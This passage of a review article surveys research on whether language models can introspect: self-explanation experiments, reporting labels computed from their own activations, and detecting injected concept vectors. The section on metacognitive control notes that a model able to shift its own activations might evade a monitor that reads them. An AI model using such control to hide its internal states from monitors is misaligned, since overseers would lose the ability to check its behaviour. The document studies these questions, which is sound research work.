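Barez and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis more strictly, requiring that the model can access internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover by analysing its behaviour. Hint removal can't meet that condition, because an outsider can get the correct result by deleting the hint and running the target again. This takes about as much computation as asking the explainer, so the advantage over Llama doesn't satisfy Song and colleagues' definition either.

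### Is a shared vector space enough?

Singh and colleagues also apply their objection about vector spaces to these experiments. In their view, a self-advantage that follows from the architecture doesn't imply a distinct kind of processing that deserves to be called introspection.

The results with related models support this objection. If the advantage came from a special relation between a model and itself, Llama-3-8B should have done worse than Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma's sibling should not have won. The objection doesn't cover hint removal, where no vector is transferred, but the ability to repeat the computation is enough to explain the advantage there.

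Belinda Li, the experiments' first author, largely accepts this mechanism and considers it a benefit. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) argues that a model can reuse its existing representations, whereas an outside explainer needs data and computation to learn an alignment. (The printed date must be a mistake, since the essay discusses these experiments.) Her definition requires only that a model explain itself more faithfully than another model does with equal resources and access to the same inputs and outputs. She also argues that users could ask for explanations in the same chat window, without special tools, and that a model trained on many kinds of explanation might learn to combine them.

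The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about what to call them. For someone labeling 100,000 features, an explainer that learns from a hundredth of the data is useful whatever its success is called. The argument about the chat window is weaker, because two of the three tasks need a vector that only someone with access to the model's internals can supply. Li herself doubts that ordinary training will teach models to locate the parts responsible for an answer. She also warns that trivial rules can solve many explanation tasks; for example, anyone can see that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

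### Mixed results with other prompts

Later studies have looked for the same advantage in less artificial settings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search mostly real user conversations for odd behaviour and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had evidently caused the error.

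Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether such edits would change a response. The training helped, even on kinds of prompts the models had not seen, but explainers trained on the other model's behaviour did as well as explainers trained on their own, so the researchers found no privileged access. It may matter that, unlike in the hint experiment, the question comes after the full conversation, so an outsider can read the original response and has to predict only the effect of the edit.

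They also tested whether access to a model's activations helps an outsider predict the effects of edits. Claude Opus 4.8 made predictions from the conversation alone, then with each of three tools that describe activations in words or as features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever how they were connected. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

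Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Qwen, the stronger explainer, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The exception was the pair of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model family do, even a stronger one. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, also had an advantage.

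A self-advantage in predicting which words matter appears in some designs but not in others. It seems more likely when the explainer has to supply the target's answers itself than when it can read them.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a deployed model to explain itself also changes its behaviour. Guo and colleagues found in *Introspective Coupling* that the explanations can still match the model's changed behaviour if enough of the training labels do.

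They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer would change without some cue, using a loss with two terms:

L = L_explain + λ · L_drift

L_explain is the error on explanations of the original model's behaviour, and L_drift is again a penalty for moving away from the original model, here in its answers. The penalty reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it, so the correct explanation sometimes differs between the original and trained models. In those cases, the trained model gave the explanation that fitted its current behaviour rather than the original's 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for judgements of people's conduct in Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals that depended on who the user claimed to be.

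Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It disappeared when they removed the drift penalty, and the explanations then fitted the original model better. They also found it in four other models, including GPT-OSS-20B.

The changed behaviour might simply have been easier to predict. To check this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model explaining itself. The result is hard to attribute to a shared vector space, because the copy started from the same weights and neither model was given a vector.

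The coupling persisted when the researchers replaced Qwen's explanation labels with explanations of Llama's behaviour, although the two models agreed on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but Qwen's explanations still fitted its own current behaviour better than Llama's.

In another test, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented subjects without training it to explain those answers. It could explain 90.5% of them. A model that had received only the explanation training explained the new behaviour no better than chance, so the ability to explain the answers depended on having learned them.

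Guo and colleagues patched activations at many layers and tokens, both while the model answered a question and while it explained its answer. In the model trained with the drift penalty, patches that strongly affected the answer also strongly affected the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. The trained model apparently explains its answers by reusing the computation that produces them.

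Unlike a memorised self-description, a report of this kind stays current when the model is retrained. But it relies on repeating the computation, so it would miss a forced expert or an overwritten neuron in the original run. It also depends on identifying which cue to consider, since each model in these experiments learned about only one type of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

### Early exit and loops

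Explainers in the layer-swap task predict which layers mattered. In some models, the number of layers a token passes through varies, and a user could ask the model directly for that number. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can state the layer at which it stopped or how many times it repeated a block of layers.

Looped models would suit such a test well. As *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) explains, they run one block of layers several times, so a block of L layers that runs U times gives the depth of L × U layers. Models in the Ouro family have a small learned gate that estimates after each pass whether the token can stop there. The number of passes a token needed is then a definite quantity that can vary from token to token and, unlike an expert's number, isn't an arbitrary label.

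Some information about when a token will stop may be available beforehand. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes two additional gates for Ouro, one that predicts the exit one pass in advance and one that predicts it before the first pass. Researchers trained both on a frozen model to help schedule server work. Such a gate is comparable to a linear probe, and even a perfect one wouldn't show that the model could put the prediction into words.

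A looped model's ability to put an internal state into words may depend on its training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares Ouro with Huginn, another looped model. When the experimenters replaced a concept Huginn was about to express with another, the new concept was among its five most likely words in 124 of 126 cases. When they injected a concept unrelated to what Huginn was computing, none of the 97 concepts tested reached its 100 most likely words. In Ouro, an injected concept became the most likely word 31% of the time. Of the models compared, only Ouro was trained to predict words after every pass, and the paper links its success to this training. That would make Ouro the better candidate for reporting its passes, although this experiment tested concepts and not the number of passes.

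A fair test would have to rule out guessing from the text. Early exit is meant to save work on tokens that are easy to predict, so an outsider could guess that "the" in a stock phrase needed few passes and a rare name needed many. To remove this cue, researchers could keep the text fixed and force a marked token through two passes in one run and three in another, then check whether the model's answer changes. (A single pass would be a poor choice, because Ouro's training didn't prepare it to produce useful output after only one.)

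In ordinary models with early exit, the exit itself could leave a trace. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that when a token stops early, the upper layers have nothing stored for it, so the software has to supply a substitute. The model might be able to detect that substitute while processing later tokens and correctly report an early exit. But the report would depend on recognising the substitute, so it could fail if an engineer changed how the software produces it.

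## Labels computed from a model's own activations

The models that reported neuron values or the effects of layer swaps needed fine-tuning first. A 2025 study tested models without changing them. Each model was shown example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked to label new sentences. The models did better than chance. Later work predicted the labels about as well from the words of the sentences alone, so the result is weak evidence that the models were reading their own activations.

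### A score for each sentence

The method comes from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. In an experiment on fear, for example, someone looks at pictures of spiders while a screen shows a fear score calculated from a brain scan, and tries to bring the score down. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. (This is a different group from the one behind the layer-swap experiments.)

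Their sentences come from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. While the model processes a sentence, the researchers average the residual stream in one layer over all the sentence's tokens. This gives a single vector h, and they measure how far it points in a chosen direction w:

a = w · h

The sentence gets the label 1 if a reaches the median for the dataset, and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt shows the model a series of sentences it has supposedly spoken, each followed by its label. The instructions describe the label as a score for "the activation of your brain". The model's task is to work out how the score is calculated and then give the label for a new sentence. The prompt doesn't reveal the direction or the layer.

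The researchers chose directions in two ways. First, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations in a given layer to tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and took the direction that best separates the two. This direction has a clear meaning. Second, they used principal components, which are computed without the moral labels. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. They tested components from the 1st to the 512th, most of which have no obvious meaning.

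### What the models could report and control

Accuracy rose with the number of examples. The models did best on the classifier's labels, less well on the early principal components, and worst on the late ones. Their accuracy always remained well below that of an "ideal observer", a simple classifier with full access to the activations. Li, Xiong and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity, and named that part the "metacognitive space".

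The researchers also asked the models to produce activations that match a given label. In the explicit version, the model wrote its own sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers put a randomly chosen sentence in the model's turn and checked whether the model's activations still shifted towards the requested label. The activations shifted in both versions, though much less in the implicit one. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 components usually moved that component more than the others on average. Prompts aimed at components 128 to 512 did not, so the researchers estimated that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions. They consider this control a safety problem because a model that can shift its own activations might evade a monitor that reads them.

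They call this monitoring because the labels come from the model's activations, not from the dataset, so in their view a model can predict a label only by monitoring the activations that define it. They distinguish the first-order process that handles the sentence from a second-order process that observes the first, and argue that the labels specify the first-order process precisely enough to test the second. They say they are not claiming to have found any ability beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

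### Guessing the label from the words

One ETHICS sentence reads "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and another replaces "loved" with "hated". The classifier's direction separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, so the two sentences will most likely get different labels. Suppose the examples in the prompt label sentences about helping people 1 and sentences about stealing and cheating 0. Anyone who spots the pattern will give the "hated" sentence a 0 without knowing that the labels come from activations, and the model can do the same.

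The classifier makes mistakes, so its labels sometimes differ from the moral ones. If it misclassifies a harmless sentence, a model that reads its own activations should answer 0, and one that goes by the meaning should answer 1. Only such sentences can distinguish the two methods, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show how the model answered them.

Singh and colleagues tested the alternative explanation in two ways, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. First, they shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. The classifier still produced a direction and gave every sentence a label computed from the model's activations, but the labels no longer followed right and wrong. The models' accuracy fell from well above chance to nearly what they would get by always giving the more common label. The result was similar for a Qwen model that can take a longer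 prompt with more examples.

This drop weakens the strongest result from Li, Xiong and colleagues, since the models had scored highest on the classifier's labels. It does not prove that the models lack access to their activations. A direction fitted to shuffled labels may capture little of the variation between sentences, and Li, Xiong and colleagues had already found that such directions are hard for models to report.

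For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average of a sentence's input embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up before its first layer. This average reflects which words occur in the sentence, but not their order or anything the network does with them. The classifier matched or beat the model on the first component when both had the same number of examples, between 100 and 400, and the results for other components were similar. So a direction with no obvious meaning can depend largely on vocabulary. The models thus do much worse than a classifier given their activations, and no better than one given only the words.

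The same objection applies to explicit control. A model that writes a kind sentence when the examples require one is using its undisputed ability to control its text, and the activations follow from that text.

### Stored knowledge against the prompt

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that look harder to guess. The researchers gave models questions along with a false claim, for example that according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX. When asked who made the car, the model then has two candidate answers, Nissan from its stored knowledge and Fiat from the prompt.

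To measure how strongly each candidate is present, the researchers let the model reason to an answer and record the residual stream at each step in a range of layers. They insert each recorded vector into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the output mentions Nissan or Fiat. A candidate's dominance is the share of vectors that produce its name. If 30 of 100 vectors yield "Fiat" and 10 yield "Nissan", the scores are 0.3 and 0.1. The difference between the two scores predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for counting how often each name appears in the written reasoning.

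The researchers then sorted each candidate's scores into low, middle and high. The model saw 30 questions with their labels and had to label new questions without answering them. The labels described an earlier run in which the model had reasoned at length. The model did no such reasoning in the test, so it had to predict how the reasoning would go rather than report on a process under way.

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, and the models scored between 0.42 and 0.54. Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers on the same labels, each using the input embeddings of only two names. One classifier used the question's subject and the prompted answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat), and the other used the stored and prompted answers (Nissan and Fiat). Neither used the question, the false claim or its source.

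| Model and label | Model's own prediction | Classifier: subject and prompted answer | Classifier: stored and prompted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, stored answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, prompted answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 27B, stored answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 27B, prompted answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

When the test set contained equal numbers of each label, Llama's prompted answers had an accuracy of 0.39, while the classifiers scored 0.51 and 0.54. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect how common the names are, since models recall facts about rare subjects less reliably and the prompt more easily changes their answers about them.

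The two names alone contain enough information to explain the models' scores. But the comparison can't show that a model reads the text worse than a classifier does, because the classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from 30.

### Three checks on the result

In one of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' controls, the examples and the test questions presented the false claim in different ways, so the model could not just learn that claims from an encyclopedia get one label and claims from Reddit another. Accuracy barely changed, at 0.45 compared with 0.47. This rules out a shortcut based on the type of claim, but not one based on the names.

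In another test, each model predicted both its own labels and the other model's on 356 questions where the two models' dominance scores differed. Both did better on their own labels. A guess based only on how common the names are would not obviously favour either model. But how well a model knows the Infiniti QX probably affects both its dominance scores and its guess about them. The model could then have an advantage over the other in predicting its own labels without observing the dominance of either answer.

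In the strongest check, the researchers kept the text fixed and injected a vector for the prompted answer into the model's activations while it read the question. The share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47% in Gemma and from 7% to 24% in Llama. Labels for the stored answer shifted downward. On the three-step scale, labels shifted by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated vector of the same size.

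The reports must therefore depend partly on the activations, though exactly what they depend on is less clear. Singh and colleagues point out that if the model infers its label from the names, injecting a vector for "Fiat" changes the information it uses. The injection may then have much the same effect as mentioning Fiat more prominently in the question. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could explain the shift. They also note that they selected the injected vectors with the same method that defines the labels, so the injection and the score are not independent.

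They have one result on whether a model uses such a signal (one of the kinds of evidence Singh and colleagues ask for). They told Llama whether to trust the user or its own knowledge when the two conflicted. On questions where it had given its stored answer, they then injected vectors for both answers, again without changing the written reasoning. The final answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the user, and in 1.4% when it favoured the model's own knowledge. They take this as a sign that the model detects the conflict and falls back on the instruction. The explanation may be simpler, since a model told to trust the user is probably already closer to switching, so the same push would tip it more often.

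### Control with a hidden target

Aoki and colleagues argue that even implicit control doesn't require access to activations. If the examples call for a morally good sentence, the model may plan one, and traces of that plan can show up in its activations when it processes the researchers' sentence instead. A test of such access therefore needs both a fixed sentence and a prompt that gives no hint of what the score measures.

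A test published in September 2026 repeats a single sentence for 50 turns and scores the model from 0 to 100 after each turn. The score comes from a linear probe that measures sentiment, moral acceptability or truthfulness from the activations. For sentiment, the score rises with positive sentiment in one condition, rises with negative sentiment in another, and is random in a third. A model that can control the activation should push it up in the first condition and down in the second. The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models at five layers each, with about 250 sentences per dataset. They also asked the models to judge the sentence, to see whether those judgements shifted too.

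For sentiment in the middle layer, the probe's reading rose over the turns under all three rules, including the random one. Across all datasets, models, layers and measures, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. That is far more than chance would produce, but the effects were small and unevenly spread. The sentiment data produced 24 of the 45, and Qwen3-8B had 19 while the larger Qwen3-32B had 6. In at least 11 of the 60 comparisons based on the probe, the activations clearly moved in the wrong direction, judging by the published p-values.

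When Aoki and colleagues told the models that a probe was reading their activations, the number of significant comparisons fell slightly, to 38, so the models' difficulty was not simply that they didn't know where the score came from.

Aoki and colleagues regard success on this test as sufficient evidence of privileged control, though they stress that failure doesn't rule out the ability. Even success may have another explanation, because the two conversations show different scores. A sentence that scores 70 under one rule scores 30 under the opposite rule, and a long run of high scores alone might make the activations more positive. The test also measures control, and a model might be able to report an activation it cannot change.

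### Replies from the original authors

As of early December 2026, neither original group appears to have published a direct reply to these criticisms. Li, Xiong and colleagues softened their abstract from "some degree of metacognition" in the first version to "a limited degree" in the version published at NeurIPS 2025, but that was before Singh and colleagues' paper. Steinmetz Yalon and Geva, who shared their data with Singh and colleagues and discussed the method with them, don't cite the critique in their revised paper. They still describe their results as "supportive evidence" of monitoring, but say that confirming a separate second-order mechanism would require studying how the model produces the labels.

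## Noticing that an activation has been altered

Labels computed from activations were largely predictable from the words alone. Concept injection avoids this problem by altering a model's activations without changing the text. Researchers add a vector for a concept to the activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. In 2025, Claude models sometimes answered correctly and almost never raised a false alarm. In August 2026, a much larger study of small open models found no such ability. The results differ partly because the researchers altered different things and asked in different ways, but researchers also disagree about what a correct "yes" means.

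### Adding a concept to the activations

For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic made vectors for 50 random words. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's residual stream in one layer just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of such recordings for 100 other words. This leaves roughly what is specific to bread. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In injection trials, the software added a word's vector to the residual stream, starting just before this question and continuing until the end of the reply.

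A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the vector also makes the model talk about bread. A model that has brought up bread for no reason can infer from its own words that something is wrong, just as any reader could. In one reply that did not count, the model denied an injection, used the word "amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer to yes.

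Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength, with the vector added about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did similarly well. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". "Yes" answers did not become more common, so the vectors don't simply make the model more agreeable.

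Most injection trials failed. Models usually did not report weak vectors, and very strong ones produced rambling or garbled text. Sometimes the injected concept appeared in a denial. For example, a model with an injected "ocean" vector reported detecting nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a higher strength. In both cases, the words the model reported detecting, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. This was an early sign that a model can detect an alteration without being able to identify it.

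In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. By default, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had added the "bread" vector to the activations before the reply, but not if he added it afterwards. The answer therefore depended on stored activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest when he added the vector just past the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

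### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey says a model shows "introspective awareness" when its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model says it is a transformer because training taught it to |
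| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through the model's earlier output | A model infers from its own odd replies that a user has jailbroken it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before describing it | A model pushed towards the word "love" completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

Injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher changes the model's state and checks whether the answer changes. Requiring the model to report a change before it names the concept tests internality. Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for metacognitive representation, which is close to the second-order condition that Singh and colleagues set. Like Morris and Plunkett, he argues that a push towards "bread" doesn't by itself explain why the model answers "yes". The model also has to register that the impulse doesn't fit the context. He suggests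 that it might do this with an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what is expected in that context.

He ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure comes from 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones.

### Eight open models at chance

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model processed a question from one of twelve standard benchmarks while software altered part of its computation, which in the main experiments was the residual stream in layer 16. Depending on the run, the software set activations to zero, scaled them, added noise or replaced them. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed and how confident it was.

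Each altered run had a matching sham run, with the same question and no alteration. Without sham runs, a model that always says "yes" would seem to detect every alteration. Mistral-7B came close to always saying "yes", reporting a change in 94.9% of readable answers after an alteration and 89.5% after a sham, while Qwen2.5-7B always said "no".

Ferrara made over 78,000 measurements. The main result, an AUROC of 0.5007, comes from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on these two models, and is precise enough to rule out an advantage over guessing of 0.15 percentage points or more. The result across all eight models was also at chance, but it is much less certain because it rests on only 508 usable pairs.

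The alterations did leave a detectable trace. A linear probe on layer 16 distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes on later layers made no errors on the 48 test cases. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report one kind of alteration, in which a random vector replaced the activations at the first three tokens. The copy correctly classified all 100 sham runs and all 100 altered runs, which used vectors it had not seen in training. A model can therefore pass the test, at least for that kind of alteration.

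Qwen's stated confidence also contained some information, although the model always answered "no". Its confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham, and separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the highest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it, but he considers the effect established.

**Impact-matched random changes.** A model may respond to any change in its activations, whatever the content of that change. To test this, Ferrara compared each targeted change with a random one. Earlier studies used targeted and random vectors of the same length, but at equal length the random vector usually disrupts the model less. He therefore measured how far each change shifted the next-token probabilities and adjusted the random one until the shifts were equal.

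The matching succeeded only for Qwen2.5-7B. The random changes to Mistral were about 40% more disruptive than the targeted ones. The other six models received random vectors of a standard length, with no matching.

The results with random changes complicate the finding that no model detected an alteration. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 4 of 88 sham runs and 6 of 90 runs with a targeted alteration, but in 38% of runs with a random one. Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of runs with random alterations and 29.5% with targeted ones. Ferrara interprets this as a reaction to disturbance in general, but the same pattern would appear if the random alterations simply made the models more likely to answer "yes". Either way, the chance-level result applies to the targeted alterations, and random ones did shift some models' answers.

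Ferrara planned three text-only observers of increasing strength but ran only the weakest, an unaltered copy of the same model. This matters little, since no model outperformed even that observer. Unreadable answers are a bigger problem. Two of the eight models failed to give a usable answer in roughly 80% to 90% of runs. In a follow-up on three models, unusable answers were also more common after real alterations than after sham ones. Counting unreadable answers as "no change" instead of dropping them turns the tiny positive effect in the main result into a small negative one.

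### Unusual prompts and injected concepts

In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" could mean either. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they made the prompt unusual but left the activations unaltered. The prompt in these trials began with lines telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi, and had to work it into every reply.

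When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting some injections with very few false alarms. But they also labelled manipulated prompts as injections. Gemma-3-27B raised no false alarms on ordinary prompts, but it reported an injection in 48.5% of trials with manipulated prompts and detected only 10.9% of real injections.

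Neither answer quite fits a manipulated prompt. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably report an injected thought. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, "prompt manipulation". Llama-3.1-70B then performed near chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

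Two details weaken this conclusion somewhat. With a differently worded prompt, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 40.2% of real injections and mislabeled 17.3% of manipulated prompts as injections. It also mislabeled 37.6% of real injections as prompt manipulation, so it was unreliable, but its answers did depend on the kind of trial. The injection layers also differ from Lindsey's. Singh and colleagues searched for the settings at which each model detected injections best, and these were all in layers 2 to 8. A vector for "sushi" added that early may affect the rest of the network much as the word itself does, which would make the injection hard to distinguish from a prompt about sushi.

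Singh and colleagues don't treat the ability to tell the two apart as a test of introspection. A model could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, or learn to recognise the signature of an injection without monitoring anything. They argue that success in the original test doesn't show that the reports are about altered activations.

### Detecting an injection and naming the concept

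Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect something and ask how much they know about it. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. (The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, but the experiment did not ask about its routing.)

Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. These rates exclude incoherent replies, which were common at high injection strengths.

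The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect related errors, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

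- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the concept word itself. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4. There were still no false alarms.
- When they stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected almost as many injections but mentioned the concept much less often, especially when the injection was in a later layer.
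- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the injection layers.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual. The vector then gradually pushes the reply towards the right word, unless the model has already settled on "apple". They compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation of what it was.

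They also found a stronger bias towards "yes" than Lindsey had. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these, so the bias explains some of the detections but not all. A test whose only control questions are simple factual ones would miss this bias.

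### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, studied what makes Gemma-3-27B answer "yes". They injected 500 concepts, mostly in layer 37 of 62, and tracked features in the feed-forward blocks of later layers.

The proposed mechanism has two stages. In normal processing, a group of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61 pushes the answer towards "no". An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of these. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections and changes of topic. Each has a small effect, but together they suppress the gate features, and the model answers "yes".

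When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from runs with an injection into runs without one, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on how often Gemma named the injected concept. When the researchers made the reply begin with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", Gemma named the concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% with the gates reset.

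This mechanism is more complex than Singh and colleagues' threshold rule for vector length. Macar and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation for which concepts Gemma detects. They also ruled out a single "yes" direction in the activations, because for pairs of easily detected concepts, a vector and its exact opposite both caused detection 23.3% of the time. Still, features that turn down a default "no" are the kind of anomaly detector that Singh and colleagues have in mind. Testing whether Singh and colleagues' manipulated prompts turn down the same gates could show whether this detector responds specifically to altered activations.

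The ability develops late in training. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, false alarms fell to almost zero only after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on good answers alone didn't have this effect.

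Training may also hide part of the ability, because assistants learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They separately trained one constant vector to improve the reports. It raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, without any false alarms. They argue that the vector mainly amplifies an existing mechanism, because injection still worked best at the same layers.

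### A "yes" that fades before the output

*Latent Introspection*, the test in which any signal has to come through the stored keys and values, found another sign that answers can understate what a model detects. The probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would continue "The answer is" with "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so in practice the model always denied the injection.

Applying the model's final output matrix to earlier layers shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. In the same study, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in ordinary runs, even when the model went on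 to answer "no".

Reading a document on how a transformer could access its earlier states helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B report injections but made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate. After Qwen read the document, "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and to only 0.8% without one. Llama's balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Other prompts worked better. The most accurate, at 84%, combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient with meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that its weights had been fine-tuned worked about as well as telling it the truth about its activations. The researchers conclude that the model can't tell what kind of intervention took place, which fits the findings of Singh and colleagues. Their control results were also less clean than Lindsey's. Injections hardly affected answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers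 to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

The study seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald on one point. Given a list of nine concepts, with the answer read from a layer near the end, Qwen picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, though it never picked "cats" or "bread". So information about the concept survives in the cache. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the stored traces of an injection may make the word more likely, as they would in any other task, without any recognition.

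### Comparing the results on one scale

These studies report their results in different ways, but one can convert most of them. For a yes-or-no answer,

AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F) / 2

where H is the share of altered runs in which the model says "yes" and F is the share of unaltered ones.

| Model and condition | Study | H | F | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | about 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
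| Qwen3-235B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, refusal direction removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | *Latent Introspection* | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanation | *Latent Introspection* | 39.9% | 0.8% | 0.70 |
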